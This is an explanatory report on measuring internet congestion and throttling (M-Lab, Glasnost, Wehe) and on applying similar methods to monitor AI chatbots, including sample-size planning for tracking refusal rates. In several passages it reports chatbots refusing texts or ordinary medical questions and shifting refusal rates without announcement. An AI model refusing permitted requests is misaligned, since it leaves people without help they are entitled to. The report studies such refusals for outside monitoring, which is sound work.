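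Still, they could check their method only because the FCC had a panel with verified plans. *Challenges in Inferring Internet Congestion Using Throughput Measurements* recommends this kind of cross-checking between crowdsourced and more systematic results. A small panel can reveal the error in crowdsourced results, which can cover places where the panel has no devices. Now that the panel has stopped reporting, researchers can't use it to check newer speed tests.

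### Four ways to collect an AI system's answers

Sending **scripted prompts to an endpoint** is the easiest method to repeat. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that covers 421 topics, most of them from the Pew Research Center's list and 20 from research on Chinese censorship. The topics are matched to 3,121 Wikipedia texts. The system biweekly prompts OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat each text, and records refusals. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing Israel-related texts substantially more often, with no announcement from OpenAI.

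The privacy risk is close to zero because the prompts come from a public encyclopedia. The measurements are biased, however, because few people ask a chatbot to recite Wikipedia and most use an app rather than an API endpoint. The cost depends on the number of prompts, systems and repetitions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing audits cost too much to run regularly on the many available endpoints. Its test requests a single token (a word or part of a word) and records the probabilities the model assigned to possible tokens, at about a thousandth of the cost of those audits. The test can show that a model has changed but not whether it now refuses more medical questions, so a team could run it often and use the full set of prompts when it detects a change.

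**Test accounts that imitate users.** Researchers can register accounts with chosen ages, locations and histories, then use the app as a customer would. For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. In a larger run of the same 60 prompts, it judged 53% of 1,200 responses harmful. Because the group wrote the prompts to seek dangerous advice, the 53% doesn't show how often real teenagers receive it. Test accounts take more work than endpoint queries because each must be registered and maintained. They may also need paid subscriptions, and the provider's terms may forbid them. They expose no real user's conversations, but the researchers have to imagine how users would behave.

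**Donated conversations.** Users can export their chat histories and give them to researchers, who can then see what people asked and how their longer conversations developed. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group. Such a sample can show how these conversations go wrong but not how often, because the researchers sought out people who reported harm. Most of the cost is in recruiting donors and removing personal details. The privacy risk is high, partly because people tell chatbots about relatives and colleagues who never agreed to take part. To estimate rates, a team could follow the FCC's approach by recruiting a panel first and asking every member for all their conversations from the same fortnight.

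**Provider logs.** The provider already has records of real use on a scale that no outsider can match. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), a team that included OpenAI staff, sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations for *How People Use ChatGPT*. Software classified the messages so that no person had to read them. The sample excluded deleted conversations, users who had opted out of having their messages used for training, and users who gave their age as under 18. These exclusions protect people, but they also mean that the data can't be used to answer the question about teenagers. The provider can analyse its logs at little cost, but outsiders can't get them without its consent. A leak of logs could expose far more people than a leak of donated chats.

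Asking scripted questions through test accounts is the most practical of these methods for measuring refusals regularly, if the questions resemble real ones. Donated conversations or logs can supply realistic questions and show how common each kind is.

### How many answers are enough

Suppose a chatbot refuses 10% of ordinary medical questions in March, and a team wants to know whether the rate has risen by April. Before collecting anything, the team has to choose the smallest rise it cares about and how often it will accept being wrong. A 5% significance level means that, if nothing has changed, the test will raise a false alarm 5% of the time. With 80% power, the test will detect a real rise of the chosen size 80% of the time. The number of independent answers needed in each month is then approximately

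n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)² before rounding, and these two values come from the normal curve for 5% significance (counting changes in either direction) and 80% power.

For a rise from 10% to 12%, the bracket is 0.09 + 0.1056 = 0.1956. Dividing by 0.02² gives 489, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 3,840 answers in each month. For a rise from 10% to 15%, the same steps give about 685 answers in each month. The team should decide what size of change matters before it sees the results, because that choice determines most of the cost.

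The formula assumes that each answer provides new information, which repeated answers to one prompt often don't. If a chatbot always refuses a particular question, asking it five times reveals no more than asking once. The usual correction divides the number of answers by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of answers per prompt, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the answers to one prompt are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if they are always the same. If a tester asks 500 questions five times each, the 2,500 answers count as 2,500 independent answers when ρ is 0, about 833 when ρ is 0.5 (a design effect of 3), and 500 when ρ is 1. More repetition soon stops helping, because with a ρ of 0.5 even unlimited repeats of the 500 questions would never count as more than 1,000 independent answers. At the same ρ, 1,200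 responses to 60 prompts would count as only about 114, unless the tester cares only about those 60 prompts.

A team can estimate ρ from a pilot run, or avoid needing it by calculating each question's refusal rate and treating the questions, not the answers, as the sample. The AI system may also treat questions on the same topic similarly, so a list with many questions per topic needs the same correction by topic.

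Asking the same questions in both months can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose the chatbot responds to each question consistently, and between March and April it starts refusing 3% of the questions and stops refusing another 1%. The overall refusal rate still rises from 10% to 12%, but about 780 questions are now enough to detect the change. This is because the appropriate test, McNemar's, uses only the questions whose outcome changed, so questions the chatbot answers both times or refuses both times add no noise. If the chatbot instead refuses at random, the team again needs about 3,840 questions.

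Another problem is that testing many topics separately increases the chance of a false alarm. AI Watchman groups its texts into 52 categories, averaging 60 texts each. A team that ran a 5% test on every category could expect two or three false alarms per system in a round where nothing had changed. The team should either use a stricter threshold or treat each alarm as a reason to collect more answers on that topic.

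### A schedule for one measuring period

The FCC's devices ran a download test every hour from 7 to 11 p.m. and one in each of three longer blocks covering the rest of the day. Time of day could also matter for AI systems if, for instance, a provider sends more questions to a cheaper model when demand is high. Outsiders don't know when a provider's computers are busiest, so dividing the day into equal blocks is a sensible start. The hypothetical schedule below spreads 3,840 answers over four weeks.

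| Part of the sample | How the team divides it | Answers in four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | Four six-hour blocks in local time, at a random minute in each | 960 per block |
| Region | Northeast, Midwest, South and West | 960 per region |
| Account type | New free accounts, free accounts with saved history, and paid accounts | 1,280 per type |
| Individual accounts | Ten for each pairing of region and account type, or 120 in all | 32 per account |
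| Questions | 3,840 drawn at random, each asked once and assigned at random to an account and time | 3,840 |

Every account asks two questions in each time block each week, on randomly chosen days. At $20 a month, the 40 paid accounts would cost $800. Each combination of time, region and account type gets 80 answers, which is enough to spread the sample evenly but too few to judge each combination separately. If one combination had a 10% refusal rate, the team could reliably detect a difference from another only if the other's rate were about 27% or higher. Comparing two account types, with 1,280 answers each, the team could distinguish 10% from about 13.6%.

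The team needs many accounts because a provider may test a new version on only some users, which makes answers from the same account resemble each other. Even a slight resemblance increases the number of answers needed. With 32 answers per account and a ρ of 0.02, the design effect is 1.62, so the team would need about 6,200 answers instead of 3,840. Adding accounts would be a better use of money than asking more questions on the existing ones.

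An equal split between account types is good for comparing them but inefficient for estimating one overall rate. If 80% of users had new free accounts, 15% had free accounts with history and 5% paid, the team would have to weight the answers to match. The 3,840 answers would then estimate the overall rate only about as precisely as 1,925 unweighted answers, because the third from new free accounts would carry 80% of the weight. A team that wants only the overall rate should divide its questions in proportion to the users. Outsiders seldom know those proportions, so they should publish the rate for each account type, so that anyone who later learns the proportions can calculate the overall rate.

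## Tracing a fault to the party that caused it

A team can establish that a service has become worse without learning who caused it. In 2013 and 2014, many customers of the large American access providers had trouble streaming Netflix, and the networks argued over who was at fault. Netflix, the access providers and the transit providers each controlled part of the route, so each could blame another.

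### The dispute over Netflix's traffic

Netflix and YouTube supplied about half of consumers' peak-time downloads in 2013, according to an industry estimate quoted in *Measurement and Analysis of Internet Interconnection and Congestion* (Clark, Bauer and colleagues, 2014). That summer Netflix began using Cogent, a transit provider, to reach Comcast and other access providers. Netflix argued that it had already paid its transit providers for a route to Comcast's customers, and that Comcast had let the links fill up by not paying to expand them. Comcast replied that Netflix had enough traffic to fill any link and could choose which transit provider carried it. On 22 February 2014 the two companies announced a direct connection, for which Netflix would pay.

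Feamster, a network researcher, reviewed both positions in Freedom to Tinker's *Where is Internet Congestion Occurring?* (2015). Feamster thought that Comcast was acting rationally in using its bargaining power, whether or not people liked it, and that Netflix was probably not filling links on purpose. Netflix had a lot of traffic to send and could not reliably tell how much spare capacity each route had.

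### How M-Lab compared the networks

In October 2014, Measurement Lab (M-Lab) searched its archive of NDT speed tests to find where traffic slowed down. *ISP Interconnection and its Impact on Consumer Internet Performance* (2014) compares pairs of networks, each made up of an access provider and a transit provider that housed an M-Lab server. The researchers called a pair degraded if downloads were slower, round trips took longer, or senders had to resend more packets than they had previously for that pair.

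In New York, M-Lab had one server in Cogent's network and another in the network of a transit provider called Internap. It had enough tests from customers of four access providers to compare them. These are the median download speeds at peak hours in January 2014:

| Access provider | From the Cogent server | From the Internap server |
|---|---|---|
| Comcast | Below 0.5 Mbps | Above 4 Mbps |
| Verizon | Below 0.5 Mbps | Above 4 Mbps |
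| Time Warner Cable | Below 4 Mbps | Above 4 Mbps |
| Cablevision | Above 4 Mbps | Above 4 Mbps |

The researchers first compared transit providers for the same access provider. Comcast's customers got a usable speed from Internap and almost nothing from Cogent. Both sets of tests crossed Comcast's own network, so a general fault there can't explain the difference. The same reasoning rules out a general fault in Verizon's and Time Warner Cable's networks as the explanation for their customers' results.

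Then they kept the transit provider the same and changed the access provider. Cablevision's customers had no trouble with the Cogent server, so neither that server nor Cogent's network as a whole had failed. The remaining possible cause was something between Cogent and each of the three slow access providers.

The timing of the slowdowns suggested that a link had too little capacity. In January 2014 customers of the three slow providers reached 4 Mbps, then the FCC's threshold for broadband, only between 2 a.m. and 1 p.m. A broken router would probably cause trouble at all hours, whereas a link with too little capacity is slow when many people are using it. Other measurements fit this explanation. In Comcast and Verizon tests to Cogent, the median round trip took more than 80 milliseconds, and senders resent more than 2% of packets. By the loss formula for older versions of TCP, those two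 values limit a single connection to about 1.3 Mbps.

Finally, the researchers looked for the same pairs in other cities. In Dallas and Los Angeles, tests to Cogent slowed during roughly the same months for customers of AT&T, CenturyLink, Comcast, Time Warner Cable and Verizon, but not for customers of Cox. Cities so far apart are unlikely to share equipment, so a local breakdown is a less likely explanation. In Washington, D.C., tests over the transit provider XO slowed in the evenings for Comcast and Time Warner Cable customers. M-Lab had only one server in XO's network and couldn't repeat the comparison elsewhere, so it drew no conclusion about the interconnection.

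The study therefore provided good evidence that the congestion was tied to particular pairs of networks. But it stated that it couldn't determine who was at fault, what the contracts required or which piece of equipment had failed.

But the study also concluded that business relationships, not major technical problems, were the root cause of the slowdowns. The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. The repetition across cities makes a broken router an unlikely cause, but a very large customer moving its traffic could affect a pair of networks nationwide, just as a stalled negotiation could.

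### Netflix's routes and the limits of the comparison

Streaming Media Blog's *New Study From M-Lab Sheds Light On Widespread Harm*, published the same week, explained why Cablevision and Cox were the two access providers that escaped the slowdown. Both had agreed to connect directly to Netflix, so Netflix's films didn't need to cross their links with Cogent. M-Lab had used these two companies as its healthy comparisons, but their direct connections to Netflix were the most important difference between them and the other providers.

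This is a convincing account of why some pairs slowed and others didn't. The blog's further claim that Netflix was ultimately responsible is harder to defend. Clark and colleagues found that Comcast's link with Cogent was already congested for four to six hours a day in February 2013. By their account, Netflix didn't begin using Cogent to reach Comcast until that summer. They also point out that neither network can expand a shared link alone. Whether Netflix sent too much traffic or Comcast provided too little capacity depends on who should have paid for the expansion, which a speed test can't determine.

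Feamster doubted even where the congestion was. Traffic for Comcast and traffic for Cablevision may take different routes inside Cogent, so one overloaded link deep in Cogent's network could slow traffic for Comcast's customers but not Cablevision's. Feamster also thought it would be a remarkable coincidence for several access providers' separate links to become congested at the same time for most of a year. A shared bottleneck inside Cogent would be a simpler explanation, but so would a surge of Netflix traffic on all of those links.

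In *Challenges in Inferring Internet Congestion Using Throughput Measurements*, published three years later, Sundaresan, Lee and colleagues identified three assumptions behind M-Lab's reasoning: networks are not congested internally, the transit and access networks connect directly, and all the links between them behave alike. The researchers had no data on internal congestion, though comments from people in the industry suggested it was uncommon. They tested the other two assumptions using M-Lab's May 2015 records of the routers between its servers and users' homes.

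The assumption of a direct connection mostly held for the companies in the dispute. It was true of 96% of the routes to Comcast, 91% to AT&T, 86% to Verizon and 75% to Time Warner Cable, but only 39% to Cox. Although these figures cover all of M-Lab's American servers and come from a later year, they weaken the evidence from Dallas and Los Angeles, where Cox was the healthy network used for comparison. A good result for a Cox customer may have reflected the state of a third network's links.

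The assumption that all links behave alike held up less well. Tests between AT&T's customers and a single server in Atlanta crossed 14 links. The busiest link, in Atlanta, carried 2,395 tests, but 820 went through Washington and 770 through New York. Averaging all the tests together could hide a congested link in one city or make a healthy link in another look congested.

Sundaresan and colleagues also asked how big an evening slowdown has to be before it counts as congestion. In M-Lab's 2015 data for one transit provider in Atlanta, AT&T customers' speeds fell from more than 10 Mbps to less than 1, which is hard to explain without congestion. Speeds also fell by about 30% for Comcast customers, whom M-Lab had used as its uncongested comparison. A drop of that size could come from neighbours sharing a cable line or from different people testing at different hours. Some of the night-time averages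 were based on fewer than 20 tests.

The researchers stressed that they were showing how easily such reasoning can go wrong, not disputing M-Lab's conclusions. Their concern was practical because, during the FCC's review of AT&T's purchase of DirecTV, a commenter cited M-Lab's study in asking the agency to make AT&T upgrade any interconnection that reached 70% of its capacity.

### Cogent's priority lane

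In late February 2014, M-Lab's tests to Cogent recovered for all the affected access providers at once, although the companies' reported deals came at different times. Measurement Lab's *Research Updates*, a follow-up to the study, examined the test packets. Each packet has a field for how urgently routers should handle it. The share of sampled tests arriving at the New York server with a priority mark rose from about 10% at the start of February to 30% on 20 February, and to about 94% within another five days.

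Cogent explained the marks on 5 November 2014 in *M-Labs data and Cogent DSCP markings* (Kilmer, 2014). The company said that, as a last resort, it had put retail customers' traffic ahead of wholesale traffic on congested interconnections. Cogent's systems listed M-Lab as a retail customer, so M-Lab's tests could speed up while films, which probably travelled in the wholesale class, stayed slow. The follow-up acknowledged that some consumers might not have experienced the recovery shown in its charts.

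The marks don't undermine the evidence of congestion in 2013, because nearly all of them appeared later, but they do make the end of the episode hard to interpret. Moving traffic to the front of a queue helps just as much at the edge, where it waits to enter Comcast, as inside Cogent's network. The sudden improvement therefore doesn't show which of the two was congested, although Streaming Media Blog's *Cogent Now Admits They Slowed Down Netflix’s Traffic* (2014) argues that it proves Cogent's own network was. The blog's complaint about secrecy was fairer. Cogent told Ars Technica that it had acted visibly and transparently, but it hadn't announced the change, and its website said that it didn't prioritise traffic by customer.

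The congestion had also affected the FCC's tests, some of which used M-Lab servers connected through Cogent. In *M-Lab SamKnows Impacts?*, Livingood (2014) asked M-Lab's mailing list whether the priority marks had affected those results. Matt Mathis, who worked on M-Lab, answered that the FCC had left out a week of measurements because of congestion beyond the access networks, and called that week's data the only interesting data of the year. An FCC official replied that the raw data for every test remained public. Leaving the week out was reasonable for a programme meant to grade access lines, but people who read only the report couldn't have learned of a fault that was affecting customers.

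### Evidence from single links

Clark and colleagues had meanwhile found a way to test one link at a time. A small computer in a Comcast customer's home repeatedly timed the round trip to the router on Comcast's side of a link, then to the router on Cogent's side. If a queue forms between the two routers, only the trip to the far one takes longer. During a week in November 2013, the round trip to the near router stayed at 20 milliseconds, while the trip to the far router rose from 20 to 70 milliseconds and stayed there for 14 to 18 hours a day.

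This is better evidence of where the congestion is than a speed test, though Feamster notes that researchers can easily misjudge which company a router belongs to and end up measuring a link just inside one of the networks. Clark and colleagues asked the operators about links that looked congested, and the informal answers supported their readings, but they said explicitly that the method can't diagnose a cause.

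After the Netflix deal, the signs of congestion disappeared from Comcast's links with Cogent and Level 3, another transit provider. Cogent's priority marks can't account for the improvement at Level 3, so the direct connection probably relieved Comcast's links. It is much less clear what happened to customers of AT&T, Time Warner Cable and Verizon whose traffic came through Cogent, because the marks alone could have produced the recovery shown for them in M-Lab's charts.

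A stronger test came later, when companies began adding capacity to the suspected links. Measurement Lab's *Monitoring Interconnection Performance Since the Open Internet Order* (2017) describes several pairs of networks that announced such upgrades. AT&T and the transit provider GTT did so in June 2015, and the median speed between them rose from 1.6 Mbps in July to 5.1 Mbps in August and kept improving. Verizon and Level 3, whose customers' evening speeds had fallen by more than half during 2014, announced an agreement in April 2015, and speeds recovered within months. Other upgrades could have happened at the same time, but a fault that goes away when two companies enlarge the link between them was very probably at that link.

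By 2017 M-Lab found few remaining cases of congestion, the main one being Comcast's connections with GTT and Tata. In *Policy Implications of Third-Party Measurement of Interdomain Congestion on the Internet* (2019), Clark, Dhamdhere and colleagues similarly found no widespread, persistent congestion between American access providers and the networks they connected to directly. They measured delays on individual links from March 2016 onwards and found a few that were congested for more than half the day on many days.

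### M-Lab's 2026 method

M-Lab now looks for faults in the middle of a route with a simpler and better-controlled comparison, described in *Detecting Anomalous Topology, Routing Policies, and Congested Interconnections at Internet Scale* (Mathis, 2026). The comparison works because M-Lab's software spreads users evenly among nearby servers, regardless of how well each has been performing. Over thousands of tests from any one access provider, each server therefore gets a similar mix of homes, plans, Wi-Fi problems and times of day. If one server's results are worse, the cause should be the route to it or the server itself.

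Mathis uses two statistics to compare the full spread of results from the two servers. The first is the ratio of their geometric mean speeds, which a few very fast lines can't dominate. The second is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference, at any speed, between the shares of each server's tests that fell below that speed. If 60% of the tests to one server and 35% of the tests to the other were below 100 Mbps, the difference at 100 Mbps is 0.25. Because the distance can come from any speed, it can reveal a problem that affects only fast connections and barely moves the average.

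São Paulo has three M-Lab servers. In the last week of November 2025, customers of the access provider Telefônica got nearly identical results from all three, which shows that the servers were working properly. For customers of Claro, another large provider, the results differed by server. Their tests to one server had a sharp peak at 100 Mbps and nothing above it, which suggests that some device was limiting each connection separately. Their tests to another had too few results above 50 Mbps, a pattern more typical of a congested interconnection. The third server gave the best results, but Mathis warns that the route to it could also have had a bottleneck.

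The even assignment addresses much of the criticism about who runs tests and when. Most tests now also record the routers along the route, as Sundaresan and colleagues had recommended. The method still can't identify the company at fault, and Mathis doesn't say that it can. If an access provider has several connections to the rest of the internet and a bottleneck behind one of them, the fault will appear to be in the middle of the route when it is inside the access network. Public charts, updated weekly, cover the 50 metropolitan areas with at least two M-Lab servers. About 60 more areas have only one server, so they can't be used for comparisons between servers.

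### Who can change an AI system's answers

An AI answer also passes through several companies, and a customer who gets a bad one usually can't tell where it went wrong. The table gives a first comparison to try for each party.

| Party | What it can change | A comparison that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weights, the recommended settings, and the template that formats a conversation for the model | Old and new weights on the tester's own computers |
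| Cloud host | Compression, hardware, the software that runs the model, and limits on the length of answers | The same weights at another host |
| Reseller | Which host receives each request | The same request sent straight to the host |
| App maker | Hidden instructions, filters, tools, and the choice of model | The app and the developer endpoint on the same day |
| User | Language, memory, personal instructions, and the chosen mode | A new account with the default settings |

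These comparisons work only when the tester can change one party and keep the others the same. A tester can do this with an open-weight model that many companies host. When one company develops the model, hosts it and makes the app, an outsider can often only compare the app with the endpoint.

Suppose a team wants to know why customers of one host complain about an open-weight model, Model A. The team sends the same 1,000 questions to three hosts and to a copy of the published weights running on its own computers. It does the same with a second open-weight model, Model B, which serves as a comparison, as Cablevision did in New York. The figures below are invented and show the share of correct answers.

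| | Team's own computers | Host 1 | Host 2 | Host 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 91% | 80% | 84% |
| Model B | 88% | 88% | 87% | 79% |

With 1,000 questions, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 3 points. Model A's 80% at Host 2 must therefore come from how Host 2 runs that model. The published weights work, since Model A does well on the team's computers and at Host 1, and Host 2's machines generally work, since Model B does well there. At Host 3 both models lose 8 or 9 points, which suggests a cause they share there, perhaps the serving software or a limit that cuts long answers short. If Model A had done badly at all three hosts and well only on the team's computers, the team would have reason to suspect a program that all the hosts use, or unclear instructions from the developer.

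The team should then repeat the test at other hours, as M-Lab did, and set the length limit and the degree of randomness itself instead of accepting each host's defaults. If Host 2's score rises to 92% when the team sets a longer limit, the host's default limit caused the lower score, and any customer can change that default.

Tracing a fault to an AI host is easier than tracing one in a network in two ways. Mathis has to rely on users being assigned evenly to servers to make each server's users comparable, but an AI tester can send every question to every host. If the model's weights are open, the tester can also run a reference copy, whereas nobody can run a private copy of the route between Cogent and Comcast. Testers have no reference copy of a closed model, but some developers sell the same closed model through several clouds, so testers can still compare those clouds with one another.

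### Faults traced to hosting

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, runs a check of this kind on other companies that host them. The check focuses on tool calls, the structured requests a model writes to have software do something, such as search the web. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test software sends a fixed set of prompts to a host's endpoint and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service. It checks whether the model called a tool and whether the call followed the required format.

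Both the number of tool calls and their format matter, as the results for 15 November 2025 in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* illustrate. On Moonshot's service, the Kimi K2 Thinking model made 1,958 tool calls, all in the correct format. On the host Fireworks, it made 13% fewer calls (1,703), also all in the correct format. A test of format alone would have rated the two services equal. The lower count doesn't prove that Fireworks gave worse answers, since some of the missing calls may have been unnecessary.

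Moonshot competes with the hosts it checks and uses its own service as the standard. The check can therefore show that a host differs from Moonshot, but not which of them serves customers better, and it wouldn't detect a fault that Moonshot introduced everywhere. A poor score also doesn't establish who has to fix the problem. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to match Moonshot's near-perfect tool calls using vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and refers readers to updated versions of the Kimi model files. So a customer could have run into the fault at a host when part of the fix had to come from Moonshot, the model's developer.

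In 2026 Moonshot released a broader set of checks along with its Kimi K2.6 model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says the company learned from hard experience that it had to make sure a model ran correctly elsewhere as well as publish it. The page gives target scores and the settings used to produce them. On the AIME 2025 mathematics exam, for example, the target is 98.4%, averaged over 32 attempts, with up to 98,304 tokens allowed per answer. A host that cut answers off much sooner could miss the target even with the correct weights, so publishing the limit lets a tester rule out that cause.

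Anthropic's faults in 2025 were harder for outsiders to trace because they happened inside one company's service. In August and early September, users of its Claude models complained of worse or inconsistent answers. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the problem looked at first like normal variation but turned out to be three separate bugs in the systems that ran the models on three kinds of hardware.

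The bugs overlapped in time, according to company dates that the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes in *Anthropic status*. One bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and became worse from 29 August. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. A 12 September entry in Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that engineers had identified the root causes, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared.

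Some users suspected that Anthropic was saving money by serving a weaker model at busy times. In its account of the bugs, which Willison quotes in *Anthropic*, the company said that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders could test part of that claim by asking the model the same questions around the clock, since a deliberate reduction at busy times should recur daily. But a daily pattern wouldn't prove intent, because a bug on machines that Anthropic used only for overflow would appear at the same times.

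A fault that affects few requests also takes many requests to find from outside. Suppose a model normally answers 90% of questions correctly, but a bug on some machines cuts this to 45% for the 1% of requests they handle. Overall accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point. By the sample-size formula used earlier for refusals, a team would need about 71,000 independent answers from before the bug appeared and as many from after it to detect the drop reliably. If each reply were labeled with the hardware and software version that produced it, the team could compare the faulty machines with the others directly and would need only about 20 answers from each group.

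## Detecting throttling and unannounced changes

Throttling slows only the traffic a company selects, whereas congestion slows all traffic on a link. A tester can look for throttling by sending two streams that differ only in the feature the company might be using to select traffic. Researchers built this paired test for home internet during a dispute over BitTorrent, a system for exchanging large files directly between users' computers.

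### Comcast and BitTorrent

In 2007 some Comcast customers noticed that BitTorrent wasn't working properly on their connections, according to the trade publication Converge Digest. *Comcast and Cox Caught Blocking BitTorrent All Day, All Night* (2008), by the campaign group Free Press, recounts how tests by the Associated Press and EFF then showed that Comcast was interfering with the traffic. The Associated Press published its findings on 19 October 2007. Comcast had repeatedly denied interfering with file sharing, and later said it managed such traffic only in a limited way, to reduce congestion.

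The interference used reset packets, which computers send to end a TCP connection immediately. While two computers were exchanging a file, equipment on the route sent each of them a reset that appeared to come from the other, so both closed the connection.

Dischinger, Mislove and colleagues point out in *Detecting BitTorrent Blocking* that customers had no tool for checking whether their provider blocked BitTorrent, and that providers didn't volunteer their policies. In March 2008 these researchers, from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany, launched a web page called Glasnost. A visitor's computer exchanged BitTorrent traffic with the institute's server while the software monitored the connection at both ends. Glasnost counted a connection as blocked only if both ends reported a reset and neither had closed the connection.

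By 15 May, 788 Comcast customers had taken the test, and 491 of them (62%) had connections blocked. So did 82 of 151 Cox customers (54%), according to Next TV's *Cox Accused Of Blocking P2P, Too*. The participants had volunteered, many probably because they already suspected interference, so the percentages don't describe all of either company's customers. But their suspicions couldn't have caused the forged resets, so the counts are good evidence that the interference was real and common. E-Commerce Times reported that it also continued at all hours, which contradicted Comcast's claim that it acted only when traffic was heavy.

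Farber (2008), in *Study*, reposted an Associated Press report in which Krishna Gummadi, one of the researchers, said that the test didn't conclusively show that Comcast or Cox was blocking traffic. The forged reset could have come from any network on the route. But the American volunteers used 310 providers, and by No Jitter's figures, 573 of the 599 whose connections were blocked were Comcast or Cox customers. Interference elsewhere on the route is unlikely to have been so concentrated among two companies' customers. Cox said in its defence that its subscriber agreement had mentioned this kind of filtering since at least 2006.

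On 1 August 2008 the FCC voted three to two to adopt its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2008) against Comcast. The order required Comcast to stop the blocking and disclose its practices by the end of the year, but imposed no fine, according to Digital Trends' *FCC Sanctions Comcast for P2P Blocking*. The *Statement of Chairman Kevin J. Martin* compared Comcast to a post office that opens a letter, decides not to deliver it, and returns it stamped "address unknown". Comcast objected that the FCC had no formal rules against what the company had done, Dow Jones reported.

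Comcast challenged the order in *Comcast Corporation v. FCC*. In April 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington set it aside because the FCC hadn't shown that it had legal authority over how Comcast managed its network. By then the practice had largely changed. MPI-SWS (2009) found that blocking had fallen significantly at Comcast and Cox within ten months. The order may not have caused much of this change, since Comcast said it had announced the same deadline for itself four months before the FCC's vote.

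### Detecting a slowdown instead of a block

A forged reset is distinctive, but a slow transfer can have many causes other than throttling. *Glasnost*, by Dischinger, Marcon and colleagues, describes a later version of the test that compares two transfers over the same route. One carries BitTorrent messages, and the other carries packets of the same sizes filled with random bytes. A second comparison changes only the port number, a label on each packet that often indicates which application sent it.

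Ordinary variation in speed was the main difficulty. Two identical transfers run one after the other could differ threefold, and running them at the same time was worse because they competed with each other. The researchers therefore ran each kind of transfer five times, for a minute each. They discarded a test if the median speed was more than 20% below the fastest, which removed about 15% of upload tests and 24% of download tests. Then they compared the fastest run of each kind, because other traffic can slow a transfer but can't speed it up. They counted a gap of more than 20% as unequal treatment. On networks they knew treated traffic equally, this rule raised false alarms less than 0.6% of the time.

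Only 40% of users stayed to the end of the full set of tests, which took 20 minutes. More than 80% finished a six-minute version, but it collected so little data that the researchers had to raise the threshold for detecting throttling from 20% to 50% to keep false alarms at 0.7%. The shorter test would therefore have missed a provider that cut BitTorrent's speed by a third.

By September 2009, 368,815 users had tried Glasnost, and in most weeks it detected unequal treatment for about 10% of them. The researchers could check it against one published policy. Kabel Deutschland, a German cable company, said that it slowed file sharing between 6 p.m. and midnight, and Glasnost detected this for all three file-sharing programs tested. It also detected a slowdown the company hadn't mentioned, in web, email and remote-login traffic that used port numbers associated with file sharing.

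### Wehe's disguised replay

Video later replaced file sharing as the main target, and more people went online by phone. Li, Akhavan Niaki and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Deployed Traffic Differentiation Practices*, adapted the paired test to phones with an app called Wehe. They recorded the traffic that YouTube, Netflix and five other apps exchange with their servers. A user's phone replays one of these recordings with a Wehe server, then replays a disguised copy with all the 0s and 1s swapped. The packets keep their sizes and timing, but equipment that searches them for a name such as YouTube's won't find it. The researchers swapped the bits instead of using random bytes because random bytes sometimes triggered special treatment. They also varied which replay went first, in case one affected the other.

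Wehe divides each replay into at least 100 short intervals and measures the throughput in each. It then compares the two sets of readings using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the statistic that Mathis uses to compare servers. For example, if a carrier limits a video to 1.5 Mbps, every interval of the original replay may fall below 2 Mbps while only 10% of the disguised replay's intervals do. The distance would then be at least 0.9. Wehe counts a difference only if it is significant at the 5% level, if at least 95% of repeated checks on random parts of the data give the same result, and if average throughput differs by at least 10%. It then runs a second pair of replays and alerts the user only if both pairs give the same result.

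A weak phone signal can still spoil one user's result, so the researchers pooled all the tests for each combination of carrier and app and looked for speeds at which many tests clustered. On Sprint's network, YouTube replays clustered near 2 Mbps and 10 Mbps, while the disguised replays clustered only near 10 Mbps. The 10 Mbps limit therefore applied to everything, and the 2 Mbps limit depended on the content.

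Between January 2018 and January 2019, 126,249 users ran 1,045,413 tests. Of the 144 providers with enough tests to judge, 30 throttled at least one app, nearly always video. AT&T and T-Mobile limited video to 1.5 Mbps, Sprint to 2, and Verizon to 2 or 4. The researchers bought prepaid SIM cards from these four carriers and found the same throttling in their laboratory. They detected no throttling at large home broadband companies such as Comcast, or at any provider in France, where it was illegal.

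Carriers had defended throttling as a way to prevent overload at busy times. The researchers could compare day with night for 71 combinations of provider and app, and in 60 of them the share of throttled tests was the same at both times. Four of the other 11 had too few tests to tell. In the remaining seven, throttling was less common in busy hours, probably because the network was already slower than the limit. So the carriers weren't responding to congestion as it arose, although a permanent limit on video would also reduce traffic at the peak.

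Users had run more than two million Wehe tests by the time of a later Internet Society article. *WeHe𝕐* (Shmeis, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to find where on the route the slowing happens. Wehe still can't detect throttling based on a server's address, because it sends its recordings to its own servers, not Netflix's. For the same reason, it would have missed the congestion between Cogent and Comcast.

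### When the limit is in the contract

Many of the limits Wehe found were published terms of a plan. Verizon sold one unlimited plan with "DVD-Quality Streaming (480p)" and another with 720p video, which probably explains its two throttling speeds. AT&T had a feature called Stream Saver that customers could turn off. A carrier can fairly reply that these customers got the service they bought.

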